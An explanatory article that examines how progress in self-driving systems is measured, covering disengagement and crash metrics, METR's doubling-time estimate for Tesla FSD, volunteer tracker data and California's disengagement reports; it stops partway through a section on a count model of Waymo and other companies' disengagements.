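# Measuring progress in autonomous driving and forecasting when driving will be automated

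## How progress in driving can be measured

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that steers, brakes and responds to traffic with little or no help from a person. Japanese engineers built a first semi-autonomous car in 1977, and university and military programmes in the United States and Europe followed in the 1980s. In 2020 the American company Waymo became the first to offer the public rides in driverless taxis, within a limited area. Driverless taxis now run in a number of cities, and several carmakers sell software that drives while the owner watches. No company has yet built a car that can drive everywhere a person can.

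Since the 2010s, companies and commentators have repeatedly predicted full automation by dates that have since passed. Such forecasts can be checked by measuring how often a system fails and how quickly its failures are becoming rarer, which can be used to estimate when it will be good enough for a given use. But companies, regulators and researchers count different things as failures, and they collect their data on different roads and with different people in the car.

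### Who is driving

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International, provides the common vocabulary. It defines six levels of automation, which differ in which parts of the driving the human does and which the system does.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback when something goes wrong | Conditions |
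|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person who must stay ready to respond | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Two of these levels matter most for measuring progress. At Level 2, which SAE International calls partial driving automation and most people call driver assistance, the system steers and brakes while a human watches the road and stays responsible. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) notes that the driver is responsible for the car at all times, however rarely they touch the wheel. This is still true of version 15, which Tesla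 began sending to customers in November 2026, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026).

Waymo's taxis operate at Level 4, which means that nobody in the car has to supervise and the system must bring the car to a safe stop by itself when it cannot continue. Remote workers may still help. In an example from SAE International, a car stops before an object in its lane, and a remote worker looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. This is remote assistance, not remote driving, because the system still does all the steering and braking.

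SAE International defines the levels of driving automation by the roles the designer gave the human and the system, so a higher level does not necessarily mean better performance. A vehicle that follows one fixed route around a university campus can qualify for Level 4, while a system that can handle almost every street in a country stays at Level 2 for as long as its maker requires a driver to supervise it.

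A campus shuttle and a city taxi differ in their operating domain, which is the set of places, road types, speeds and weather in which a system is designed to drive (engineers say "operational design domain"). Tesla lets owners use its driver assistance on nearly any road but keeps the human responsible. Waymo removed the human driver and restricted its cars to mapped parts of chosen cities, then enlarged those areas. Progress therefore means needing the driver less often for Tesla, and largely means driving without one in more places for Waymo.

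### What there is to count

Progress in automated driving can be measured with four kinds of evidence. Takeover records show how often automated driving ended with a human taking control, whether a person or the system initiated the change. Crash records count collisions, usually above some threshold of severity. Benchmark scores measure how well a system handles a fixed set of recorded or simulated driving situations. The size of a company's service can be measured in cars, paid rides, driverless miles or cities, but it depends on funding and permits as well as driving ability.

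A takeover, which engineers call a disengagement, is a switch from automated to human control made by the driver or the system. The term has caused much confusion. For years California required companies that tested automated cars to report disengagements annually. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined them as cases where the technology had failed or where safety required the test driver to take control immediately. But the California Department of Motor Vehicles' (DMV) *Final Statement of Reasons* described the same duty as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Taking the wheel early as a precaution clearly counts under the second description but arguably not under the first. The DMV abolished the requirement in 2026 because, in its view, the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety.

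One remedy is to count only critical disengagements, those that the driver judged necessary for safety. This excludes routine cases but makes the count depend on how cautious the driver is. The takeover also prevents anyone from seeing what the car would have done next. Outsiders can interpret the count only if the definition of "critical" is public. Tesla announced version 15 with a claim that it had improved the "critical intervention rate by 25x", but *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* notes that the company disclosed neither what it counts as a critical intervention nor the baseline for the comparison.

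Crash figures are more reliable because a collision leaves evidence, but they too depend on who was in the car. Tesla reports one major collision per 6,006,200 miles with FSD engaged, over 12 months in North America, and counts a crash against the system if it was active in the five seconds before impact. A person was supposed to be watching during all those miles, so the figure measures the software together with a driver, attentive or not, and doesn't show how the software would perform alone. Waymo's crash rates are better evidence about a driverless system because they come mostly from cars with nobody on board to step in.

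### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Tests differ in whether the system's decisions affect what happens next. In an open-loop test, they do not. Researchers show the system a recorded drive and compare the path it plans with the path the human driver took. If the system would steer 20 centimetres too far to the left, the next frame still comes from the recording, with the car in the middle of the lane, so the error does not carry over.

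In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change the situation it then faces. If an error puts the car 20 centimetres off course, the system must plan its next move from there, perhaps from a camera angle that was rare in its training data, and a second error may add to the first. Other drivers may also react. If the car hesitates at a junction, for example, another driver may go first. All driving on real roads is closed-loop, and so is driving in a simulator that responds to the system's commands. A weakness of simulators is the sim-to-real gap, which is the difference between how a system performs in simulation and on the road.

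Open-loop tests are inexpensive and easy to repeat because any laboratory can run a new model on the same recordings. A system with a good score plans much as the recorded driver did at each moment, but it may still be unable to finish the trip, because small errors have no chance to build up in the test.

### From miles between failures to a chance of success

The most common summary of road performance is miles between failures, the miles driven divided by the number of failures, which may be disengagements, crashes or injuries. A simple model converts this average into the probability of completing a drive without a failure. It assumes a constant failure rate, so each mile carries the same small risk regardless of what happened earlier.

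If a system averages m miles between failures, the chance of a failure in a very short stretch of s miles is about s/m. A drive of d miles contains d/s such stretches, and the system must get through all of them. Multiplying the chances gives (1 − s/m) raised to the power d/s, which, as the stretches become shorter, approaches:

chance of driving d miles without a failure = exp(−d/m)

Setting this to one half and solving for d gives the distance that the system completes half the time:

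distance with a 50% chance of success = m × ln 2 ≈ 0.693 × m

A system that averages m = 400 miles between failures has a 50% chance of driving about 277 miles without one. This distance is shorter than the average because a few long runs without failure pull the average up. The system has a 97.5% chance of completing a 10-mile trip, or about one failure in 40 such trips. The distance it can drive falls to about 42 miles if the required chance of success is 90%, and to only 4 miles if it is 99%.

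METR, a research organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, used the ln 2 step to compare driving with other skills. It usually measures an AI system by its time horizon, the length of task that the system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) counts an hour of driving without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task.

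Failures cluster at awkward junctions, in heavy rain and around roadworks. For example, a system might average 100 miles between failures in cities and 1,000 on highways. If half its 100-mile trips are entirely in cities and half are entirely on highways, it completes about 64% of them. Applying the formula to the average failure rate gives 58%. The error is modest here but grows with the length of the trip. The average is also of little use to a commuter whose daily route includes one bad junction, because the system may fail there every morning.

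### Doubling time

If a measure grows exponentially, a single number describes its pace: the time in which it doubles. For a start value and an end value that lie a time T apart,

doubling time = T × ln 2 / ln(end value / start value)

If a system's distance between failures rises from 100 to 400 miles in 24 months, it has doubled twice, and the formula gives a doubling time of 24 × 0.693 / 1.386 = 12 months. The result is the same whether one enters the average distance between failures or the distance with a 50% chance of success, because the second is always 0.693 times the first and the factor cancels in the ratio.

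The formula uses only two readings, so an error in either changes the answer. If the true end value in the example were 300 miles, the doubling time would be 15 months. Researchers with more data usually fit a trend through many readings, which reduces the effect of such errors, but fitting a trend does not help if all the later readings come from easier roads.

### Exposure and the choice of roads

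A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, the miles or hours over which they occurred. Ten crashes in a million miles is a better record than five in a hundred thousand. The main American crash database lacks exposure data. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, collects its crash reports from makers of both driver assistance and driverless systems. When NHTSA first released the data, it warned that it had not adjusted them for the number of vehicles or the miles travelled, and that they could not be used to compare manufacturers. In a 2026 comment, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, asked NHTSA to require standardized reporting of miles alongside crashes.

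The number of miles driven also limits what a collision-free record can show. Tesla estimates that the average American driver has one major collision per 660,164 miles. By the constant-rate formula, a system exactly that safe would have about a 5% chance of driving 2 million miles without one. A company therefore needs roughly 2 million miles without a major collision before it can claim, with the customary 95% confidence, that its system is safer than that average. Tesla's separate Robotaxi service had driven nearly 2 million miles without driver supervision by the end of September 2026, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*. That would be barely enough to support the claim, even if the service had had no major collisions.

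Those miles were also comparatively easy. Tesla's robotaxis keep mainly to low-speed routes and mostly avoid highways and the more complex parts of each city, while the average for human drivers includes all of these. An easier operating domain raises miles between failures even if the system does not improve. The imaginary system with 100 miles between failures in cities and 1,000 on highways averages about 182 miles if it drives equal distances on both. If 90% of its miles were on highways, it would average about 526. If that shift took place over a year, the formula would give a doubling time of under eight months, even though the software had not changed.

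Conversely, a company that opens its service to snow or faster roads may report a flat failure rate while its system improves considerably. To limit this problem, METR weighted city and highway miles equally in its analysis of Tesla's driver assistance, though this doesn't correct for other differences, such as weather. METR also acknowledged that owners may switch the system on only where they trust it, which would make it look better than it is.

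Comparisons with human drivers depend on which drivers are used as the benchmark. Tesla claims that FSD is nine times safer than a human, based on 6 million miles per major collision for FSD and 660,164 for the average driver. Tesla's own figure for its cars driven manually with active safety features on is 2,031,221 miles, which reduces the advantage to about three times. No independent auditor has checked any of these numbers.

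### Level and trend

A system's performance and its rate of improvement are separate facts, and either can mislead on its own. METR found that AI agents operating a computer through its screen or browser had time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks, but the horizons were growing at similar rates. For Tesla's driver assistance, METR estimated about 0.6 doublings a year, slower than in the other domains it examined. METR said Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but did not publish the data needed for the same calculation, so the best available trend comes from what is probably the weaker system.

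A system that starts far behind can take a long time to catch up, even if it improves faster. Suppose one system drives 10,000 miles between failures and doubles that distance every two years, while another drives 400 miles and doubles it every year. The second system would need more than nine years to match the first.

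## METR's doubling time for Tesla's driver-assistance system

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published by METR in July 2025, estimates that Tesla's time horizon doubles 0.6 times a year, or about once every 20 months. METR had until then measured AI systems mainly on software and research tasks, and the study tested whether the exponential growth it had found there also held in other kinds of work. It covered nine domains, including driving with Tesla's FSD. Time horizons on the study's software and reasoning benchmarks doubled every two to six months.

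### What a time horizon measures

METR usually has skilled professionals carry out a set of tasks, about 170 in the original study, and records or estimates how long each task takes them. An AI system then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that gives the system's chance of success at each task length. The chance falls as tasks get longer, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which it reaches 50%. For example, *Cross-domain time horizon*, a preliminary post that preceded the study, put the 50% time horizon of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at about 110 minutes on a set of difficult science questions.

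In a later note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) stressed that a time horizon is the amount of human labour a system can replace with a 50% success rate, not how long the system can work unattended. The estimates are also imprecise, and METR's figure for the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR is more confident in the trend than in any single value, because software horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude and a twofold error at one end hardly changes the slope.

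The Tesla estimate is sensitive to errors in individual values because, at 0.6 doublings a year, the horizon grows only about 3.5 times in three years. That rate is a doubling time of about 20 months. If the last value were half the true value, the true doubling time would be 13 months, and if it were twice the true value, 45 months.

A four-hour drive is mostly a series of short drives, whereas a four-hour programming task is usually a different kind of problem from a four-minute one. The driving data also contain no set of tasks of different lengths. METR had only an average distance between failures, so it used the constant-rate formula to calculate the drive length with a 50% chance of success. Tesla's time horizon is therefore a measure of reliability expressed in hours.

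### METR's method for driving

METR took its data from the FSD Community Tracker, a public website where Tesla owners log their drives. For each version of FSD with enough data, it used the average distance these volunteers drove between disengagements, giving city and highway miles equal weight. It converted distance to time by assuming a speed of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways, then multiplied the average time between disengagements by ln 2, or about 0.693.

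Suppose volunteers using one version average 60 miles between disengagements in cities and 180 on highways. One way to apply the equal weighting is to average the two failure rates, which gives one disengagement per 90 miles, with half of those miles in the city. At METR's speeds, 45 city miles take 1.5 hours and 45 highway miles take 0.75 hours, so the average time between disengagements is 2.25 hours. Multiplying by 0.693 gives a 50% time horizon of 1.56 hours, or about 94 minutes.

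The assumed speeds affect this horizon but not the doubling time. METR applies the same speeds to every version, so they cancel, along with ln 2, in the ratio of one version's horizon to another's. The 50% threshold makes the horizon sound more useful than it is. METR points out that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating, and driving is surely one of them. By the constant-rate formula, the longest drive that the system in the example has a 98% chance of completing without a disengagement is less than three minutes.

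METR describes success as driving without a disengagement and doesn't specify a critical one. The size of its result is consistent with counting disengagements of all kinds. In the preliminary post, Tesla's horizon was roughly similar to the one for software, which was then about 1.5 hours. This can be checked against tracker data that Dominik Roth extracted for a 2026 reanalysis on his blog. On version 13.2, volunteers averaged 444 miles between critical disengagements, which would mean a horizon of 7.7 hours at an average of 40 miles per hour. But they completed 96.5% of drives without a critical disengagement and only 80.2% without any disengagement. By the constant-rate formula, disengagements of all kinds were therefore about six times as frequent as critical ones, which reduces the horizon to about 75 minutes.

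METR thus probably counted every disengagement, including those in which the driver only wanted a different lane. If so, its doubling time of 20 months measures how quickly takeovers for any reason became rarer. Dangerous errors could have become rarer at a quite different rate.

METR cautions that owners may use FSD only where they trust it, which could distort the trend in average distance as well as its level. The average will rise more slowly than the software improves if drivers grow more confident and begin to use FSD on difficult streets, and faster if they learn which junctions to avoid.

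A reader of *Cross-domain time horizon* objected to the choice of Tesla, arguing that only the best system in a field matters and that Waymo's numbers would be more informative. METR's researcher replied that he would love to have them, but Waymo published crash and injury data rather than disengagements, and only from September 2024. He had seen claims of one Waymo disengagement per 17,000 miles but did not believe them without a precise definition of what was counted.

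The preliminary post also gave a faster rate for Tesla's system, a sixfold improvement in three years, or a doubling about every 14 months. The finished study put the doubling time at 20 months. The post included a warning about possible data problems. The six-month gap between two estimates from one organisation in one year gives a fair idea of how much the result depends on how the data are handled.

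### The FSD Community Tracker

Elias Martinez, a former US Marine and one of the earliest FSD testers, runs the tracker, which he developed with help from a Canadian Tesla owner. Drivers log problems on the car's screen as they occur and upload the record later (Hetzner, 2025, *‘Elon is gambling’*). The site recognises its top contributors every week, which makes logging something of a friendly competition.

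Researchers use the tracker because Tesla publishes no disengagement data. For two months in 2024, the company announced improvements in miles between disengagements, such as "4x", but according to Electrek's *Tesla self-driving videos don’t do anything, give us the data*, it never gave the actual distances. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has twice shared the tracker's results approvingly, which Electrek took as a sign that they are at least close to Tesla's internal figures.

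The FSD Community Tracker counts a disengagement when the driver had to steer, brake or accelerate because of something the car did or failed to do. The disengagement is critical if the driver acted for safety, for instance to avoid an accident, stop the car from running a red light or get it off the wrong side of the road. It is non-critical if the driver acted because the car was in the wrong lane or handled a merge badly, or as a courtesy to another driver. A light tap on the accelerator when the car hesitates does not count as a disengagement.

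These definitions are clearer than anything Tesla has published, but the driver still decides which category applies. If the driver brakes because the car is slow to brake for a queue, one volunteer may log a near-accident and another a matter of comfort. Drivers' incentives can also change over time. Tesla now shows owners a "streak" of miles without a manual disengagement, and InsideEVs' *Critics Slam Tesla's Gamification Of FSD As Driver Hits 25,000-Mile Streak* describes drivers who let minor infractions pass to keep their streaks. Some took over by unbuckling their seat belts while moving or pressing the park button, because neither ends a streak. If tracker volunteers do the same, recent versions will look better than they are.

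Roth queried the tracker's database for every tester number from 1 to 600 and found only 387 people with data. They volunteered, live in North America and tend to be experienced FSD users. Roth's figures for miles per critical disengagement vary widely by state, from 2,524 in Texas to 345 in California and 80 in Oregon. A few active volunteers who move, stop logging or join from another state could therefore shift the average even if the software did not change.

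Each version also has few recorded failures. In 2025, Electrek found 40,000 miles of data on version 13.2.9, with 342 miles per critical disengagement, or about 117 disengagements. Earlier builds of 13.2 had averaged more than 500 miles between disengagements over some 50,000 miles, or about 100 disengagements. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large if the events were independent, so the newer build was probably worse. But the events aren't fully independent, because a volunteer who meets the same bad junction every day logs the same fault many times.

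### The version 14 spike

Tesla began sending version 14 to some customers in October 2025. After just over 4,000 logged miles, the tracker showed 732 miles per critical disengagement, which Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding* described as below the 800 to 1,200 miles Electrek had expected. The logged miles include only about six critical disengagements, so the data are consistent with any true average from about 340 to 2,000 miles and can't show whether version 14 fell short of expectations or exceeded them.

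The figure for version 14.1 then rose to more than ten times that value, and the figure for 14.2, which followed, was far lower. Roth's code contains the tracker's values for each version:

| Version | Miles per critical disengagement, all roads | Same, city only | Drives with no critical disengagement | Drives with no disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | 177 | 121 | 92.2% | 57.0% |
| 12.5 | 273 | 129 | 93.2% | 74.0% |
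| 13.2 | 444 | 217 | 96.5% | 80.2% |
| 14.1 | 9,263 | 4,109 | 99.8% | 84.1% |
| 14.2 | 1,642 | 696 | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| 14.3 | 1,750 | 853 | 99.0% | 64.5% |

Published accounts give the peak as either about 4,100 or about 9,300 miles. The lower figure is for city driving and the higher is for all roads. Roth writes of 9,300 "city miles", but his code labels the number as total miles.

Versions 14.2 and 14.3 still went almost four times as far between critical disengagements as 13.2. This distance grew by about the same factor in city driving as overall, so a shift towards highway driving does not explain the gain. Some observers, including a stock analyst who follows Tesla, read the fall after 14.1 as a collapse in safety. The comparison with 13.2 does not support a claim that strong, though 14.2 may have been worse than 14.1.

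Roth tested three explanations for the fall: inexperienced newcomers had diluted the sample, the software had become worse, or the 14.1 figure had been unreliable from the start. His analysis is one person's unreviewed work, but he published the code and many of the numbers, so readers can check his reasoning.

The first explanation is plausible because Tesla gave 14.1 only to early-access users but released 14.2 to about 1.5 million cars with a free 30-day trial. Roth removed testers who had logged less than 50 miles and found that the share of drives without a critical disengagement changed by at most half a percentage point on any version, and not at all on 14.2 and 14.3. This supports his conclusion that newcomers had not caused the fall, but the filter is weak because a new user can pass 50 miles in a few days.

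Half a point can also be a large change when failures are rare. On 14.1, removing those testers raised the share of drives without a critical disengagement from 99.4% to 99.8%, so the share with one fell from 0.6% to 0.2%. The peak therefore depended heavily on which testers were in the sample.

Roth compared the same people on versions 13 and 14 to test whether the software had become worse. Only 17 testers had usable data on both. Their share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by 1.6 percentage points on average, and 12 of the 17 improved or held steady. This is some evidence that version 14 as a whole was no worse than version 13, although the method excludes anyone who had no critical disengagement on one of the two versions. The comparison combines all builds of version 14, so it cannot show whether 14.2 was worse than 14.1.

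Roth favours the third explanation, that a small group of early users had some unusually clean drives and the average later settled at a realistic level. This is probably right, but two of his arguments for it fail. In one, he contrasts the collapse in distance between versions 14.1 and 14.2 with the share of drives without a critical disengagement, which he says "barely moves". But the two measures show the same change, since the share of drives with a critical disengagement rose about 5.5 times, from 0.2% to 1.1%, and the distance fell by a factor of 5.6.

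He also cites an extremely wide confidence interval for 14.1, but the interval in his code is narrow, from 9,138 to 9,388 miles. That precision would require roughly 20,000 critical disengagements and nearly 200 million logged miles, far more than the volunteers recorded, so the interval cannot reflect the real uncertainty. The better argument is that 14.1 had few users and that its average had been 732 miles shortly before.

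Roth also notes that 76% of tester records for version 14 contain no critical disengagement, which is less impressive than it sounds because short records would produce the same result. He takes it as a sign that the software is so reliable that the measure is becoming hard to compute. But at 1,950 miles per critical disengagement, his overall figure for version 14, a tester who logs 535 miles has a 76% chance of recording none.

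The one clear deterioration in the table is in the share of drives with no disengagement of any kind, which fell from 83.1% on 14.2 to 64.5% on 14.3. Roth attributes the drop to one build, 14.3.2, in which Tesla had rewritten part of the underlying software and owners reported false braking and navigation errors. He sees a recovery in the next build. If trips stayed about the same length, drivers on 14.3 took over roughly twice as often as on 13.2, even though critical disengagements were about a quarter as frequent. Counting all disengagements, as METR probably did, would therefore show the system getting worse since 2025, while counting only critical ones would show a fourfold improvement.

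### How the endpoint changes the doubling time

The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the choice of start and end points, as an early claim by Musk shows. In January 2025 he praised tracker data in which highway miles per critical disengagement had risen from 85 on version 12.5 to 724 on version 13.2, calling it "exponential improvement". The older builds were at most half a year old, so this would mean a doubling about every two months. But Tesla had replaced hand-written highway rules with a neural network partway through version 12.5, as Hetzner (2025) explained in *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving*. The starting value therefore included an older kind of software, and improvement after the switch looked much more linear.

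City driving had improved far less over the same period, from 21 to 40 miles between disengagements according to Martinez. Both values are about a fifth or a sixth of those in Roth's data for the same versions. Martinez may have counted all disengagements, which would account for most of the difference, but Hetzner presents the numbers as covering only critical ones.

Roth's longer series begins with version 10.12.2, at 128 miles per critical disengagement. The table shows the results of the two-reading formula for different stretches of the series, with 10.12.2 dated to mid-2022.

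| Start | End | Time between | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.12.2, 128 miles | 13.2.9, 395 miles, May 2025 | 36 months | 22 months |
| 10.12.2, 128 miles | Version 14 overall, 1,950 miles, June 2026 | 48 months | 12 months |
| 10.12.2, 128 miles | 14.1 at its peak, 9,263 miles, October 2025 | 40 months | 6.5 months |
| 13.2.9, 395 miles | Version 14 overall, 1,950 miles, June 2026 | 13 months | Under 6 months |

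The doubling time in the first row is close to METR's 20 months, although METR probably counted a different kind of disengagement. METR's study ended before version 14 existed. Adding one more year of data almost halves the doubling time, and nearly all of the drop comes from the step between versions 13 and 14. Two readings on either side of one major release are too few to tell whether Tesla has moved to a faster trend or made one large jump.

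The final value may also be slightly too high. The tracker's average for version 14 overall, 1,950 miles, is higher than its values for both 14.2 and 14.3, presumably because it still includes the 14.1 drives. Using the 14.3 figure of 1,750 miles instead lengthens the doubling time in the second row from about 12 months to nearly 13.

Some of the dates in Roth's code are wrong. He dates 13.2.9 to mid-2024, but Hetzner reported that Tesla released it in May 2025. He dates 12.6.4 to mid-2023, which cannot be right if its predecessor, 12.5, was still recent in January 2025. He dates 10.12.2 to the start of 2022, which appears to be several months too early. With that date, the first two doubling times in the table would be about 25 and 14 months.

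Roth fitted a trend to six versions and got a doubling time of 0.97 years. He gave each point half the weight of the one after it, so the June 2026 value carries about half the total weight, and correcting the date of version 13.2.9 only raises his result to 0.98 years. His result agrees with the 12 months in the table, but this is weak confirmation because both estimates depend mainly on the same final value.

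Monthly figures avoid the problem of release dates, but the result is still sensitive to the end date. According to Roth's data, volunteers completed 61.9% of drives without a critical disengagement in February 2022, 88.6% in August 2025 and 99.2% in December 2025. If the average trip length stayed the same, the failure rate halved every 21 months between February 2022 and August 2025. Extending the period by four months, to December, shortens the halving time to 8 months. By May 2026 the share had fallen to 98.2%, and extending the period to that month gives a halving time of about 11 months.

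A doubling time of about 20 months thus describes Tesla's progress up to mid-2025 reasonably well, and a doubling time of about a year fits the period up to mid-2026. The second figure is much less certain because it depends on one release, a small group of volunteers and a period in which Tesla began rewarding drivers for not taking over. Data on version 15 will help show which rate continues.

### Tesla's crash figures

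Tesla bases its own safety figures on far more driving. In November 2025 it reported 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion North American miles with FSD engaged, or one per 5,109,476 miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). Tesla's published average later rose to 5.3 million miles per major collision and is now 6,006,200. With more than 700 collisions, chance has little effect on the average, so the uncertainty is mostly about what it measures and what Tesla compares it with.

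Philip Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, argued that the fine print undermines every one of Tesla's headline claims, and noted that the "US average" car is more than 12 years old. Tesla's own data show how much the car matters. Manually driven Teslas had one major collision per 855,000 miles without active safety features and one per 2.2 million miles with them, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026).

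Tesla acknowledges that differences in reporting may skew the national average in either direction. It cites a government estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries go unreported to police. Tesla's newer *Article 39* dashboard compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, and finds 40 to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD across road types. This is a better comparison than the national average, but a human still supervises the car and chooses when to switch the system on.

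Roth tried to connect these crash figures to the tracker. He divided 5.3 million miles per major collision by 1,950 miles per critical disengagement and obtained about 2,700 critical disengagements for every major collision. This ratio is not stable enough to convert one measure into the other. The November 2025 crash figure came mostly from version 13 and earlier, and dividing it by version 13.2.9's 395 miles per critical disengagement gives about 13,000. The ratio fell by almost a factor of five because the distance between critical disengagements rose fivefold while the distance between collisions hardly changed.

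There are several possible reasons. The crash figure covers the whole fleet, including older cars that cannot run version 14, while the tracker covers a few hundred enthusiasts. Many collisions may have causes that takeovers do not reflect, such as another driver hitting the Tesla. Drivers may also have become less attentive as the system improved, intervening less often but missing more of the remaining errors. A change in Tesla's method may also contribute, since Senator Markey's office noted in a letter that the company's claim of "85% less crashes" rests on a revised methodology.

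Critical disengagements can't be compared directly with major collisions, because a critical disengagement is an error that the driver caught, while a major collision usually involves an error, by someone, that nobody caught in time. Predicting how FSD would perform alone requires knowing what share of critical disengagements would have ended in a major collision if the driver had done nothing. At 1,950 miles per critical disengagement, a share of one in 100 would mean a major collision every 195,000 miles, far worse than Tesla's estimate of one every 660,164 miles for the average American. A share of one in 1,000 would mean one every 1.95 million miles, far better than the average American. FSD would match the average American at a share of about one in 340.

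According to Electrek, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads FSD at Tesla, said that driving without supervision requires as many miles per critical intervention as humans drive between collisions, or about 700,000. This is the strictest possible standard because it treats every critical intervention as a collision that the driver prevented, which surely overstates the danger. Tesla has not published its own estimate of the share of critical interventions that prevent a collision, and the tracker's volunteers cannot observe what would have happened if they had not taken over.

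## California's disengagement reports

From 2014 until 2026, California's DMV required every company with a testing permit to report its disengagements and test miles each year, whereas the takeover figures for FSD come from volunteers. The DMV reports include takeover figures for Waymo, whose rate of improvement METR did not estimate.

### What companies had to report

The DMV made the rule under section 38750 of California's Vehicle Code, which covers autonomous vehicles. A company's first report covered the period from the day it received its permit to 30 November of the following year, and each later report covered the 12 months from 1 December. The California Code of Regulations required companies to report, for every disengagement, the type of road, a plain-language description of the circumstances, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had ended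 automated driving. Companies also had to report how many miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month, so anyone could calculate disengagements per mile.

Seven companies filed the first reports, which covered the period up to November 2015. The counts and mileages below come from Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers*.

| Company | Disengagements | Autonomous miles | Miles per disengagement |
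|---|---|---|---|
| Google (later Waymo) | 341 | 424,331 | 1,244 |
| Volkswagen | 260 | 14,945 | 57 |
| Delphi | 405 | 16,662 | 41 |
| Nissan | 106 | 1,485 | 14 |
| Bosch | 625 | 935 | 1.5 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 967 | 1,337 | 1.4 |
| Tesla | 0 | Not stated | Unknown |

Google's cars went about 900 times as far between disengagements as Mercedes-Benz's. Some of that gap probably comes from differences in what the companies tested and what they chose to report.

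California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) lists the driving that the reports left out: private roads, other states, simulation, any system below SAE Level 3, and all driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs for commercial service. The exemption for deployment matters most for measuring progress, because once a system is good enough for commercial service, its miles in that service drop out of the data, leaving only the driving that the company still considers a test.

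This makes even the statewide mileage hard to interpret. The Robot Report noted that companies drove 9,068,861 test miles in the year to November 2023, 3,267,792 of them driverless. The next year, the total halved to 4,498,066 and the driverless part fell to 552,895, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). The year after, the total rose above 9 million again. Companies may have tested less in the middle year or shifted driving to deployment permits, and the totals do not show which.

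The California Legislature's *CA AB3061*, a 2023–2024 bill, would have extended disengagement reporting to deployed cars from July 2025, but the DMV still listed deployment among the exemptions in February 2026.

### Waymo's record from 2014 to 2019

Waymo's distance between disengagements rose about tenfold between its first report and the late 2010s.

| Period | Disengagements | Miles | Miles per disengagement |
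|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 to November 2015 | 341 | 424,331 | 1,244 |
| December 2015 to November 2016 | 124 | 636,000 | 5,129 |
| December 2017 to November 2019 | 224 | About 2.7 million | About 12,000 |

The figures in the second row come from *The Numbers Don't Lie* (Davies, 2017), which also said that disengagements were "down 19 percent from 2015". That percentage matches neither the number of disengagements, which fell by 64%, nor the rate per mile, which fell by 76%. Errors like this are a reason to recompute the rates from miles and counts.

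Hardware or software discrepancies caused most of the takeovers in 2016, according to Davies, though such failures had already become much rarer during the first reporting period. Google's cars averaged 785 miles between failures of the autonomous technology in the last quarter of 2014 and 5,318 miles a year later, according to TechYes, a site that mirrors articles from The Verge. Much of the early improvement therefore seems to have come from fixing faults in an immature system. Faults that recur in the same form are relatively easy to find and fix, and later gains may have been slower because many of these had already been fixed.

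The next table applies the two-reading formula to these averages, dating each one to the middle of its period.

| Window | Change in miles per disengagement | Time between | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report to 2016 | 1,244 to 5,129 | 13 months | 6 months |
| 2016 to 2017–2019 | 5,129 to about 12,000 | 30 months | 24 months |
| First report to 2017–2019 | 1,244 to about 12,000 | 43 months | 13 months |

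By late 2018, the average distance between disengagements was about 12,000 miles. A forecaster who had extended the six-month doubling time from the 2016 average would have expected about 135,000.

The amount and location of Waymo's testing also changed. The early miles were mainly in suburbs around Mountain View, according to Automotive Fleet's *Google's Self-Driving Software Still Learning*. Waymo drove 636,000 miles in 2016, but all companies together drove only about 500,000 in the following reporting period, so Waymo must have cut its Californian testing sharply. CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicles Permit Holders Report More Than 2 Million Test Miles* (2019) reported that the statewide total then rose to more than 2 million, so Waymo may have expanded its testing again. The 24-month doubling time understates how much the system improved if the new miles were on harder streets, and overstates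 it if they were on easier ones.

The average of about 12,000 miles is similar to the 17,000 that METR's researcher doubted, and it is based on a legal definition, though a loose one.

### Testing the trend with a count model

Comparing two averages cannot show whether a change is larger than chance would produce. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, addressed this with monthly data on 479 disengagements from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox, covering December 2017 to November 2019.

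Their model treats the number of disengagements in a month as a random count whose expected value depends on how far the company drove:

expected disengagements = miles × exp(α + βt)

Here t is the month, α sets the company's starting rate and β is its monthly trend. A company that drives twice as far should have twice as many disengagements, so more testing does not count as worse performance. If β is negative, disengagements per mile are falling, and miles between disengagements double every ln 2/|β| months.

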